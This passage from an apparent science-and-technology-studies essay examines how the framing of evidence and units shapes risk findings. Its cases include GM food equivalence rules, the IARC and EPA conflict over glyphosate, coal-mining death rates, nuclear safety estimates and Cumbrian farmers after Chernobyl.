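The following year, FAO and WHO brought 27 experts to Geneva to review the concept. The experts kept it but described it more modestly. *Safety aspects of genetically modified foods of plant origin* (2000) states that applying the concept "is not a safety assessment in itself". It is a starting point that shows assessors which differences to investigate, and composition alone cannot establish that a food is safe.

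The experts also said that animal tests might be necessary in some cases, such as foods likely to form a large part of the diet, gene products that people had never eaten, and modifications that affected several metabolic pathways. Where assessors needed to know about long-term consumption, the minimum was generally a 90-day feeding study, with the highest dose as large as the animals could eat without nutritional imbalance. The experts knew of no other strategy that would give a better assurance of safety.

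They blamed some of the criticism on a "mistaken perception" that a finding of equivalence was the end of an assessment. That explanation is too kind to the regulators. EU law from 1997 let a company sell a food made from a GM plant simply by notifying the European Commission, provided the food was substantially equivalent to an existing one and no longer contained any GM organism. Other GM foods needed full authorisation. Schauzu lists 12 GM foods and groups of ingredients on the EU market, 10 of which had entered by notification. National authorities gave opinions on such foods, so the data did get some review, but a finding of equivalence still allowed these products to be sold without full authorisation.

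The Geneva experts also described changes that routine comparisons would have missed. Such comparisons can reveal differences only in the substances that somebody has chosen to measure. Researchers modified a rice for brewing sake to contain less of one protein, glutelin, and it turned out to contain more of others, called prolamins. The usual measurements of total protein and amino acids would not have shown this, though it could have affected nutrition or allergies if people had eaten the rice. "Golden rice", which researchers engineered to make beta-carotene, unexpectedly accumulated related pigments that standard nutritional analysis would also have missed. Neither change was known to be harmful, and conventional breeding also has unexpected effects.

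The category was therefore a reasonable first step, though the EU wrote it into law before anyone had defined it properly. It also affected what evidence companies produced, because once regulators had accepted a food as equivalent, companies did not have to test the whole food on animals for months and had little reason to do so voluntarily.

Nobody can say whether such tests would have changed any decision, because there are no results to examine. One reason to doubt it is that whole-food feeding studies are insensitive. The Geneva experts also thought that long-term effects specific to GM food were highly unlikely, and that observational studies of consumers would probably fail to detect any against the background of harm from ordinary food. They wrote that well-designed randomised trials could investigate the question but would be difficult to conduct.

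### Regulating the plant or the method

Lawmakers must first decide which foods need a comparison. They can base the decision on the product, meaning the food's properties, or on the process, meaning the method used to make it.

The FDA chose the product as its category. Its 1992 policy, as Miller described it in 1999, covers all new plant varieties, however breeders made them. The agency looks more closely if a food contains a substance completely new to the food supply, or an allergen in an unexpected place, such as a peanut protein in a potato. It also does so if toxin levels have risen or major nutrients have changed. Otherwise it relies on the breeders' usual checks, which are mostly chemical analysis, inspection and tasting.

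This approach assumes that genetic engineering carries no special risk, as the OECD's experts had concluded in 1986. According to Schenkelaars Biotechnology Consultancy, a few FDA scientists warned in the early 1990s that GM foods carried different risks, but the agency disregarded the warnings. Expert committees in the United States and Canada later found too little evidence for the simple view that genetic engineering is precise.

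The EU chose to regulate GM organisms by the process used to make them. Its 2001 law predates gene editing, which changes DNA at chosen places, but in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covered organisms made by such new techniques. The ruling was hard to enforce because a laboratory sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from one with the same natural mutation. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a new regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). According to the European Commission, it will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the existing GM rules.

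The regulation covers plants made by editing a plant's own DNA or adding DNA from plants it could be crossed with. It divides them into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding. In these, a developer may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) at a time, or delete any number, but may make no more than three such changes in the part of a gene that codes for a protein. Longer insertions must come from the existing breeding pool and meet further conditions. The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the plant's genome. The remaining plants are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. England's 2025 regulations treat what they call precision-bred plants much as the EU will treat category 1, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

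EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes this as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic makeup. The shift is only partial. Plants with genes from species they could not be crossed with stay under the old law. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones, but their seed must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. The regulation also excludes herbicide-tolerant plants from category 1, partly because growing them badly can produce resistant weeds. Its preamble says this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", but the exclusion applies only to plants made by the new techniques.

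The meaning of "equivalence" has also changed. In 1993 the OECD's experts were comparing what was in the food, whereas the EU's criteria for category 1 concern only changes to DNA. Developers can therefore obtain category 1 status before their first field trial in the EU. General food law still applies to these plants. If a category 1 food's composition has changed significantly in ways that affect its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, it counts as a "novel food" and needs a risk assessment. But finding such a change means measuring the food's composition, which the category 1 criteria do not require.

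The French agency ANSES questioned the scientific basis of the criteria when the Commission proposed them. The European Food Safety Authority's panel on GM organisms replied that plants with these types and numbers of changes already exist. This supports the claim that an edited plant need be no more unusual than an ordinary one. It does not show that counting changes predicts risk well, since altering one nucleotide can disable a gene while altering 20 may do nothing. Miller's old objection also applies, because nobody counts the mutations in a conventionally bred plant before it goes on sale. Any limit will also separate nearly identical plants somewhat arbitrarily. Bread wheat has six copies of its genome, so a variety with 120 small edits can qualify for category 1, while one with 121 needs a risk assessment.

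## How the choice of evidence and units changes a risk finding

The EU's lawmakers chose to measure how far a new plant departs from an old one by counting changes to DNA, but they could have used another measure. People who assess chemicals and machines also have to choose what to count, and that choice alone can produce opposite findings, as happened with the weedkiller glyphosate.

Glyphosate, long the active ingredient of Monsanto's Roundup, is the world's most widely used pesticide. In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In September 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Each agency used its own five-step scale at the time, and IARC put glyphosate on the second-highest step while the EPA put it on the lowest.

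*How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compares the two agencies' evidence on the genotoxicity of glyphosate, meaning damage to genetic material that can start a cancer. It traces much of their disagreement to three choices. Each agency had to decide whether to rely on companies' unpublished studies or on published ones, whether to judge the pure chemical or the product as sold, and whether to consider people who eat traces of glyphosate or people who spray it.

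### Whose studies to use

Benbrook went through the laboratory tests, or assays, that the two agencies had listed. Companies with glyphosate products to register had commissioned 95 of them, and one was positive. Another 117 had appeared in journals, and 84 of those were positive. The gap hardly depends on what the laboratories tested. For pure glyphosate, 1 of 52 company assays and 35 of 52 published ones were positive. For formulated weedkillers, the counts were 0 of 43 and 49 of 65. (Five more published assays tested AMPA, the main substance glyphosate breaks down into, and all were positive.)

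The EPA relied mostly on the company studies and IARC mostly on the published ones. Both policies are defensible, because IARC's lets outsiders check the evidence and the EPA's uses studies that follow regulators' test guidelines, which make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

Published results may exaggerate how often glyphosate harms DNA, because scientists who find no damage may not publish their results. But this publication bias would have to be enormous to explain the gap between independent and company results. If only 5% of independent assays had been positive, which is still well above the companies' rate, 84 positives would imply 1,680 assays, more than 1,500 of them unpublished. Benbrook points out that companies may also have run tests they never submitted, and nobody can tell how many.

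The two groups also ran different tests, which matters more. Sorting Benbrook's counts by type of assay, without AMPA, gives these numbers of positive results:

| Type of assay | Company studies | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Direct damage to DNA | 0 of 2 | 56 of 65 |
| Micronuclei in live mammals | 1 of 29 | 9 of 19 |
| Other | 0 of 13 | 18 of 26 |
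| All | 1 of 95 | 84 of 117 |

Each side could accuse the other of padding its count of assays. More than half the company assays looked for mutations in bacteria, a cheap test in which glyphosate almost never gives a positive result. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Several companies had to meet the requirements for their own brands, but they then ran dozens more tests, in which Benbrook sees little value beyond a longer list of negative results. More than half the published assays measured direct damage to DNA, which cells can often repair, and most of those assays were positive.

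Setting both kinds of test aside narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Both groups often tested live mammals for micronuclei, pieces of chromosome left outside a cell's nucleus after damage. One of 29 company assays of this kind was positive, compared with 9 of 19 published ones.

Some of the remaining difference may come from how people define a positive result. Companies sometimes discount a response because the dose was excessive, the chemical was poisoning the cells in some other way, or people would not take it in by that route. These can be good reasons. Dying cells, for example, break up their own DNA. Benbrook counts an assay as positive if it produced a statistically significant response at even one dose and at least one of the agencies agreed. A laboratory that tests five doses of a harmless substance, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each, has a 23% chance of at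 least one false alarm. This is a weakness in his measure, but it would not by itself produce positives in nearly half the published micronucleus tests. He adds that outsiders generally don't know how regulators check the companies' reasons.

Benbrook has an interest in the answer. He declares in his paper that he has served since September 2016 as an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate products and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and that this work included assessing the same genotoxicity evidence. He also declares that the lawyers had no role in the paper. He published his tables, so sceptics can check his counts.

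Some critics of IARC's classification of glyphosate also had interests in the dispute. *Four expert panels say data don't support IARC's classification of glyphosate* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2016) reprints the abstract of a 2016 review in which the panels reached that conclusion. Benbrook lists the review among those that Monsanto commissioned. The journal later issued an expression of concern because the authors had not accurately disclosed Monsanto's involvement, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that had asked for a retraction.

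IARC's main tables contained 118 assays. The EPA cited 40 of the 54 that used mammals or mammalian cells but only 11 of the other 64. Toxicologists generally give more weight to evidence from mammals when assessing effects on people, so the EPA was not simply passing over inconvenient papers. But 24 of the 51 assays it cited had tested formulated weedkillers, and the EPA gave those little weight.

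### What people spray and who is exposed

Users always spray glyphosate as a mixture, in products that typically contain between 2% and 60% of it. The other ingredients include surfactants, which help glyphosate through the surface of a leaf and can also help it into mammalian cells. But all the long-term animal studies that companies submitted used pure glyphosate. The EPA stated that its chapter on genotoxicity was about pure glyphosate, and it put the studies of products in an appendix.

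The EPA described the greater toxicity of formulations as a hypothesis and was investigating it with the National Toxicology Program, a federal research programme. The programme's early results, which Benbrook cites, showed formulations cutting the viability of human cells by more than 90% at concentrations 20 to 50 times lower than pure glyphosate. Killing cells in a dish, which washing-up liquid also does, is not the same as causing cancer. But the result supports Jasanoff's complaint that testing chemicals one at a time can miss their combined effects.

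By Benbrook's own counts, whether a test used pure glyphosate or a glyphosate product mattered much less than whether it was a published test or a company test. Published tests were positive 67% of the time for pure glyphosate and 75% for the products, while company tests were almost never positive for either.

The EPA concentrated on the traces of glyphosate that people take in with food and drink after farmers have used it legally, but a worker with a leaking backpack sprayer may have weedkiller soaking his back for hours. Exposure also varies widely among people who do not spray. In a study of 82 pregnant women in Thailand, glyphosate levels in maternal and umbilical cord blood varied by a factor of 100 to 200. IARC gave weight to three studies of people who lived or worked near spraying, which found genetic damage in four of the five groups examined. One of these studies compared the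 same people before and after exposure and found significantly more micronuclei afterwards. The EPA gave such studies little or no weight. The laws it administers limited its choice, because they direct it to assess the typical risks when people follow the label.

Benbrook thinks IARC would probably not have called glyphosate a probable carcinogen if it had limited itself as the EPA did. This kind of evidence would support the framing explanation, because it links a different but defensible question to a different answer. But Benbrook is guessing what a committee would have done, and he leaves out part of IARC's reasoning. IARC also found sufficient evidence of cancer in laboratory animals and limited evidence in people, which under its rules is ordinarily enough for "probably carcinogenic", even without evidence of DNA damage.

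### Hazard and risk

IARC classifies hazards, which means it grades the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at some dose. It doesn't estimate how many cancers the substance causes at the doses people receive. The EPA's conclusion was about risk, since it applied to doses "relevant for human health risk assessment". A chemical can be a probable carcinogen in IARC's sense and still be unlikely to cause cancer in people who eat traces of it in bread. The WHO has ties to both conclusions, since IARC is its cancer agency and the EPA lists a joint FAO and WHO expert meeting on pesticide residues among the bodies whose conclusions agree with the EPA's.

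This reconciliation explains only part of the disagreement. IARC found "strong evidence" that glyphosate damages DNA, while the EPA saw no convincing evidence that it causes mutations in animals that swallow it. The agencies disagree partly about what glyphosate can do, and better exposure figures would not settle that. A hazard label of the kind Winner prefers also has a practical drawback, because it gives the same warning to a shopper and a professional sprayer.

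In late 2025, the US health department asked the NIEHS, a research institute, to evaluate whether glyphosate is associated with cancer. The researchers originally planned hazard assessments that would grade the evidence. According to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*, they dropped the grading when they turned the work into journal articles.

Readers drew their own conclusions from three papers on glyphosate and cancer published in November 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) describes strong evidence from animals and some inconsistency in the human studies, and treats the papers as confirming IARC's finding. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, replies that the papers contain no new data and do not support much of a link.

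The Center for Biological Diversity also writes that the institute and the EPA used the same body of evidence and differed mainly in their rules for assessing it. This probably overstates the overlap, since the EPA relied heavily on unpublished studies. But how assessors weigh studies can clearly matter as much as which studies they admit. The EPA may be changing which evidence it uses, as it has asked the public to suggest further peer-reviewed studies for its next assessment (EPA, 2026).

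### What the Supreme Court decided about the label

John Durnell of Missouri used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He sued Monsanto in 2019 for failing to put a cancer warning on the label, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). On 25 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto.

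The Court decided the case under the federal pesticide law, FIFRA, which forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. A company must use the label the EPA has approved, and the EPA had approved Roundup's without a cancer warning. The Court held that federal law barred a state-law claim over the missing warning because the claim would impose a different requirement.

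The Court decided who controls the label. It did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, whether it caused Durnell's, or whether the EPA had chosen the right studies. Other claims, such as those over product design or fraud, may still go ahead, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

The absence of a warning on a pesticide does not mean that regulators found no hazard. Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026) explains that FIFRA requires warnings that protect people against "unreasonable" risk, and that the test of what is unreasonable takes the pesticide's economic and social benefits into account. IARC does not consider those benefits when it classifies hazards.

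The judges disagreed about how to describe the federal requirement. Durnell argued that Missouri and FIFRA both required the same thing, an adequate warning. The majority thought this far too general and took the requirement to be the particular label that the EPA had approved. In her dissent, Justice Jackson described it as FIFRA's ban on misleading or inadequate labels, which continues to apply after approval. She pointed out that the EPA had once penalised Monsanto over a Roundup label that the agency had approved, because the label did not warn that the product could leak. Durnell's claim therefore added to federal law under the majority's description but not under hers.

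The choices behind the EPA's finding matter more after the ruling, because a jury that finds IARC's evidence more convincing can no longer hold a company liable for leaving a cancer warning off an approved label.

### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Disputes can arise even when everyone accepts the same records. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) give an example from US coal mining in *Science, Values, and Risk*. Between 1950 and 1970, mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by accidental deaths per employee.

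Both can be true because of how the two rates are related:

deaths per ton = (deaths per worker) ÷ (tons per worker)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 miners dig 10 million tons of coal in a year and 20 of them die in accidents. That is 2 deaths per 1,000 miners and 2 per million tons. Twenty years later, better machines let 5,000 miners dig 15 million tons, and 11 die. The job has become a little more dangerous, at 2.2 deaths per 1,000 miners. But each miner now digs 3,000 tons instead of 1,000, so deaths per million tons have fallen to about 0.73.

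Kunreuther and Slovic think deaths per ton is the better measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, while a union leader may prefer deaths per employee. Total deaths in the hypothetical mine also fell, from 20 to 11, which matters to anyone who wants fewer miners to die. None of this would reassure a miner deciding whether to keep the job. All these measures also leave out miners who die years later from breathing coal dust, because the records cover only accidents.

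From examples like this, Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that danger is real but "there is no such thing as 'real risk'". The coal figures support a more modest conclusion, that the choice between the two rates depends on what somebody wants to know. The rates themselves are facts about the mines, and anyone with the records would calculate them the same way.

### Reactors and meteorites

Choosing a unit is harder when the harm has never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen. Its summary put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year, about the same as the chance it gave for a meteorite killing that many.

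Nobody had a record of such accidents to count, so the team calculated the figure with fault trees. The psychologist Fischhoff, in *Risk*, explains that a fault tree sets out the events that must occur for a particular accident to happen. Analysts estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. If a single flood can disable both pumps, joint failures could be far more frequent. Fischhoff calls the overall estimates from fault trees "typically quite imprecise".

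The comparison with meteorites hid that imprecision, since readers saw a familiar but remote danger instead of a wide range of possible values. It also included only deaths soon after an accident. The study estimated later cancer deaths separately, so a reader who saw only the comparison would have missed much of the harm.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the calculation behind the comparison. The group endorsed the use of fault trees but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. Because of this review, the comparison lost official support in January 1979, when the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stated that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later did not refute the figure,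 because it caused no immediate deaths.

### Surviving and dying

Wording can matter even when the unit stays the same. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky tested this in 1982 by asking people to imagine that they had lung cancer and were choosing between surgery and radiation. Some people read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at various times after each treatment, while others read how many would have died. For surgery, the first group read that 68 patients would be alive after a year, and the second group read that 32 would have died.

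When the figures described survival, 18% of people chose radiation over surgery, compared with 44% when the figures described deaths. Kunreuther and Slovic's draft reverses these two percentages, although the McNeil team had reported that surgery was more attractive when the figures described survival.

Ten of every 100 patients would die during or soon after surgery and none during radiation, but 34 would be alive five years after surgery, against 22 after radiation. Telling people that 10 patients would die draws more attention to the immediate danger of surgery than telling them that 90 would live, which helps explain the direction of the effect. The effect was as strong among doctors as among other people. However, the respondents were only imagining the illness, and real patients can ask questions before choosing.

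This is equivalence framing, and it is easier to correct than the choice of units in coal mining. Anyone can turn 68 survivors into 32 deaths by subtraction, and a doctor can give the patient both numbers. Converting deaths per ton into deaths per miner also requires knowing how much coal each miner dug.

### Who gets to define risk

Slovic later argued that defining risk is an exercise of power, because whoever controls the definition controls which solution looks rational. A different definition may change which option seems safest or most cost-effective.

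Control over how a risk is defined plausibly gives the EPA power over glyphosate in the United States, because the agency can attach legal consequences to its finding. IARC's classification is widely quoted, but IARC cannot approve or ban a weedkiller. Control over a definition is also seldom complete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had every reason to defend its own study, yet it withdrew its support for the summary after a review by outside experts. In the McNeil experiment, whoever chose the wording affected people's choices without having any authority over them. The doctors' answers suggest that a physician might influence patients in the same way without noticing.

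Power over a definition also depends on who has the data. A union that prefers deaths per miner to deaths per ton can calculate it if the mining companies publish their employment figures. Recalculating a finding is much harder when nobody has done the relevant tests. Benbrook counted 38 assays of direct DNA damage on formulated weedkillers. Companies had commissioned none of them, so an EPA official would have had no company results to compare with the published ones.

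## How much control framing gives, and over whom

Benbrook's counts show zero company tests of formulated weedkillers, so that gap is on record. An issue that never reaches a council or a regulator may leave no such record. Political scientists have argued since the early 1970s about whether anyone can study such issues. The argument matters because a claim that framing controls disputes is worth little if no evidence could count against it.

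### Issues that nobody raised

Bachrach and Baratz's nondecisions are issues that never get as far as a decision. Raymond Wolfinger (1971) argued in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that the concept assumes an unrealistic picture of politics and needs data that researchers can seldom get. He thought that even the data they can get would not show who holds power.

Wolfinger took some of his best material from Bachrach and Baratz's *Power and Poverty* (1970), which reported on Baltimore and redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger observed that, by this definition, a decision-maker seems to make a nondecision every time he wins. It is hard to think of anything the city could have done that the definition would exclude. The Baltimore examples included conservative appointments to city boards,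 liberal majorities on city task forces, and a business association's support for racial integration, on the grounds that it kept middle-class and militant black residents divided.

Silence can also mislead researchers about who has power. In the 1950s, a researcher in Seattle identified a "power structure" of big businessmen by their reputation for influence. Most of them favoured a proposed law against compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to support it publicly, and the proposal failed. A researcher who took silence as a sign of weakness would have had to conclude that the most powerful men in Seattle were victims of power. Wolfinger also went back to the study of Springdale, where school administrators had kept their grievances to themselves. The study also describes a community club that pushed the village board to act. When a proposal had enough support, the board gave in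 because it feared that the proposal's backers would run rival candidates.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, criticized Bachrach and Baratz more constructively, for treating covert control, in which somebody keeps an issue off the agenda, as the same thing as the general bias of a community's values and procedures. They defined nondecisions as always protecting the decision-makers, but a general bias can work against anyone. A custom of unanimous votes, for example, may silence a school administrator one year and frustrate the mayor the next. Anyone who says that framing "controls" a dispute needs to say which of the two they mean, because only covert control requires someone to exercise it.

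The best answer to these critics is to compare places. If two towns have equally dirty air but people in only one of them argue about it, a researcher can look for differences that explain the other's silence. Matthew Crenson did something like this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which examined what influenced the pollution issue in 51 cities. Debnam admired his ingenuity but complained that the cities had become "little more than statistical artifacts". That is a fair complaint if the aim is to understand how power works in a particular city, but it matters less if the aim is to find out whether issues go missing at all, because 51 cities are much better for that than one. But even a strong correlation between a city's silence and, say, its dependence on one employer would not show whether the employer had asked for silence or people had guessed what it wanted.

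Jasanoff's *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* describes how three governments framed genetic engineering. American regulators, as with GM food, looked mainly at products. British policymakers continued to worry about the process. In Germany the dispute was also about the state, because the technique seemed to give it unregulated power to reshape nature and human identity, and Germans wanted a law devoted to genetic engineering as a whole. The question of state power was central in Germany but hardly arose in Washington, although the same research was available in both countries, which is good evidence that the American frame left something out.

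This comparison is weaker evidence that the frames caused the differences in policy. Germans had reasons from the Nazi era to distrust state-sponsored science, and interests explain some other national differences quite well. The United States and Britain, which produced acid rain, were less eager to control sulphur than Canada and Norway, which received it. Jasanoff considers such explanations ad hoc because they appeal to economics in one case and history in another. She prefers to look for lasting national styles of politics, but concedes that political culture is hard to measure and that many scholars regard it as whatever remains when other explanations have failed. Three countries are too few to separate the effects of culture from those of history and money. Different justifications can also lead to the same policy, as they did when most of Europe and the United States informally stopped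 building nuclear power stations.

### When people hear both sides

In a typical framing experiment, such as the one on lung cancer, each person sees only one frame. This makes the experiment a poor model of a public dispute, where the other side usually answers back. Some researchers have therefore also tested what happens when people see competing frames.

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political issues. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions overall, but only small effects in the more realistic studies with competing frames. Its effects on behaviour were negligible. Psychologists conventionally call an effect medium if it is about half a standard deviation. An effect of that size, which is noticeable but hardly amounts to control, would put the average reader of one frame above roughly 69% of the readers of the other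 on a scale of opinion.

People also resist frames when they have already taken a side. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel et al., 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a highly politicised Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters fell back on their existing party attachments whichever way the frames and party cues pointed. Earlier experiments had often used issues that few people cared about, where people resist frames least.

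Many technical disputes begin as issues on which few people have a party line to follow, such as how many nucleotides a plant breeder may replace. The Swiss result therefore probably applies better to GM food after it became a public cause than to the expert meetings of 1990.

A bigger difficulty in applying these experiments to technical disputes is that they measure persuasion, while much of the framing in these disputes does not depend on persuading the public. Parker could decide which of the Windscale objectors' concerns counted without winning them over, and substantial equivalence affected the testing of food bought by people who had never heard of the concept. Framing can therefore have a large effect on what a regulator knows even if it has little effect on public opinion.

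Outsiders can sometimes defeat a powerful organisation's frame. In 1998, a small cotton seed company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a way to make a crop's seed sterile, so that farmers could not save it for the next season. The company saw this as a way to protect biotechnology firms' intellectual property. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, an activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named the technique after the film *The Terminator* and campaigned against it as a threat to poor farmers. Monsanto backed down, though the product was still years from the market. Jasanoff, who tells the story, thinks the campaign did what official procedures had failed to do. The activists had a vivid name, strong allies and an opponent with a reputation to lose. People who object to how an agency counts laboratory assays seldom have any of these advantages.

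### When events intervene

An event can change people's minds when a rival argument can't. People living near American nuclear power stations had presumably heard the arguments against nuclear power before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but only the accident turned them against it.

Something similar happened to the sheep farmers of the Cumbrian fells, who lived near Windscale. After a reactor there caught fire in 1957, nearby farmers had to pour away contaminated milk for several weeks, but they showed no open hostility to the industry. They largely kept out of the Windscale Inquiry in 1977, and could easily have seemed content. Then, in 1986, radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident fell on their pastures, and contamination stayed high in a crescent close to the plant, by then known as Sellafield. Many farmers told Wynne that they blamed Sellafield, citing the secrecy after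 the 1957 fire. He concluded that Chernobyl had brought out mistrust that had built up in private.

If he is right, the farmers are a good answer to Wolfinger, because they had a real grievance that was absent from the public record until the Chernobyl accident, 2,000 kilometres away, brought it out. But Wynne interviewed them after the accident, and people who have just lost money and trust may remember more doubt than they felt before.

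After a disaster, according to Jasanoff, organisations often accept only the lessons that fit the assumptions they already held, as the chemical industry did after Bhopal. Disasters can still reveal missing evidence. Regulators learned how little anyone knew about the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals only after accidents had exposed people to dioxin and PCBs. But this happens only when the harm is sudden or conspicuous, unlike a small rise in a common disease.

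### The analyst's frame

If every account of a dispute selects some facts and leaves out others, so does an STS scholar's account. A selective account can still be true, so this does not refute the framing explanation. But readers should ask of the scholar's account, as they would of an inquiry's, whether another reasonable selection would lead to a different conclusion. The question applies to Wynne, for example, who had been an objector at the Windscale Inquiry before he studied the plant's neighbours.

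A more serious problem comes from the symmetry principle, a rule of method associated especially with the sociologist David Bloor. It requires researchers to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. A historian who follows it will examine the training, interests and evidence of two rival groups of chemists, rather than say that one group believed the evidence and the other was prejudiced. There is a good reason for the rule. As Collins and Evans (2002) point out in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, an explanation of how scientists reached a consensus risks being circular if it takes the outcome for granted.

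Realists object that this can leave out the most important cause. Scientists now think that caesium stays mobile in peaty soil partly because it does, and they kept measuring high levels in sheep until they had to change their minds. An account that mentions only careers and institutions cannot explain why the measurements stayed high. During the "science wars" of the 1990s, some critics went further and accused STS of treating science as no better founded than any other belief, and sociologists of knowing too little science to analyse it.

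Collins and Evans call some accounts of their field from that quarrel "ludicrous", but they concede that sociologists work hard to learn the science they study and sometimes fail, which would make little sense if expertise were only a label people give each other. They also concede that relativism cannot tell a government whom to consult. They compare their task to hammering a piton into "the ice wall of relativism" without bringing the wall down.

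The realist objection is right about symmetry as a philosophy, but it does little to weaken symmetry as a starting point for research. It weakens the framing explanation even less, because that explanation assumes there are facts and is about who decided which ones were relevant. STS scholars who criticise experts generally rely on facts too. For example, Wynne's account of scientists who would not listen to farmers is persuasive largely because the scientists were wrong about the soil.

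### Who should choose the question

Jasanoff wants institutions to adopt "technologies of humility", her term for habits of thought for dealing with what nobody can predict. These would supplement predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. They would concentrate on framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning, which means asking what a project is for, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how anyone can know.

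For the council with the incinerator, framing would mean letting residents discuss the consultant's terms of reference before he started work, when it would still be easy to add recycling. Vulnerability would mean asking who was most likely to be the one person killed every 50 years. Risk assessors usually sort people by physical traits such as age, but how well someone copes also depends on their history, where they live and whom they can turn to. Distribution would mean comparing who saves money with who lives downwind. Learning would mean that, if the incinerator later broke down, the council would hear the neighbours' explanation as well as the operator's, because people without power can see the causes of a failure differently.

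Kunreuther and Slovic's coal figures support a similar case for public participation, because miners have as much right to choose the measure of risk as the analysts who calculate it.

Jasanoff does not think participation is enough. Citizens often lack the knowledge and money to use formal procedures, or officials consult them after the main options are fixed. Openness can also make a dispute worse. In 1998, Senator Richard Shelby added a clause to a US spending bill that gave the public access to data from publicly funded research. His immediate target was a Harvard study of fine particles in the air, which the EPA had used to justify a strict standard. The new right could help citizens understand the standard, but could equally help an industry attack the study. Jasanoff calls the force of her own four concepts "untested", and she reports no case in which an agency adopted all of them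 and made better decisions as a result.

Collins and Evans worry about where participation should stop. They accept that decisions made by experts alone lack legitimacy, and they credit STS with showing that people who are not certified scientists can have useful knowledge. But STS had not established how far beyond certified scientists a claim to technical judgment extends, a question they call the "problem of extension". Without a boundary between experts and the public, there are no grounds for excluding anyone from deciding whether a reactor vessel will crack.

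Collins and Evans's solution is to separate two reasons for having a say. Every citizen has a political right to help decide whether the country should have reactors, but only people with specialist knowledge, certified or not, should contribute to the technical part of the decision. Collins and Evans call the ability to contribute to a field "contributory expertise", and distinguish it from "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold an informed conversation with the people who do the work. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because a layman is by definition not an expert. They also treat scientists as ordinary citizens outside their own specialisms.

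Collins and Evans don't say in their scheme who sets the boundaries of a technical question. They exclude astrologers, who also have long experience of a difficult skill, because astrology is not continuous with science. They admit that they have almost nothing to add to this except a preference for a society in which scientists judge scientific matters. Most readers will share that preference about astrology, but it is less help to a ministry deciding whether a farmer's knowledge belongs in a study of radioactive fallout.

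### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

After Chernobyl, scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects of the fallout in Britain as negligible. On 20 June 1986 the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, including about 500 farms in Cumbria. Scientists expected the caesium in the sheep to fall below the limit within three weeks, but the government then extended the ban indefinitely. It soon released most of the Cumbrian farms, but 150 were still under restriction when Wynne wrote about them in 1992.

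The forecast failed because it came from observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't take it up. In the acid, peaty soil of the fells, the caesium kept passing from the soil into the grass, then into the sheep, and back into the soil. Officials meanwhile advised farmers to keep their lambs until the levels fell, and some who followed this advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

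The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about their own work. They suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner valley grass, but there was so little of it that one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". To test whether a mineral called bentonite would lock up the caesium, they spread it on fenced plots and compared the sheep there with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

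Collins and Evans see this as a failure to use experts. The farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, and in some respects they knew more than the ministry's scientists. The scientists needed only to learn enough about sheep farming to combine the farmers' knowledge with their own. Failing that, the farmers could have sent someone able to discuss the science in the scientists' terms, as American AIDS activists did when they learned enough medicine to argue about clinical trials. On this reading, the case does not support the idea that the public at large should judge technical questions, because few members of the public have the farmers' knowledge of how sheep behave when fenced in.

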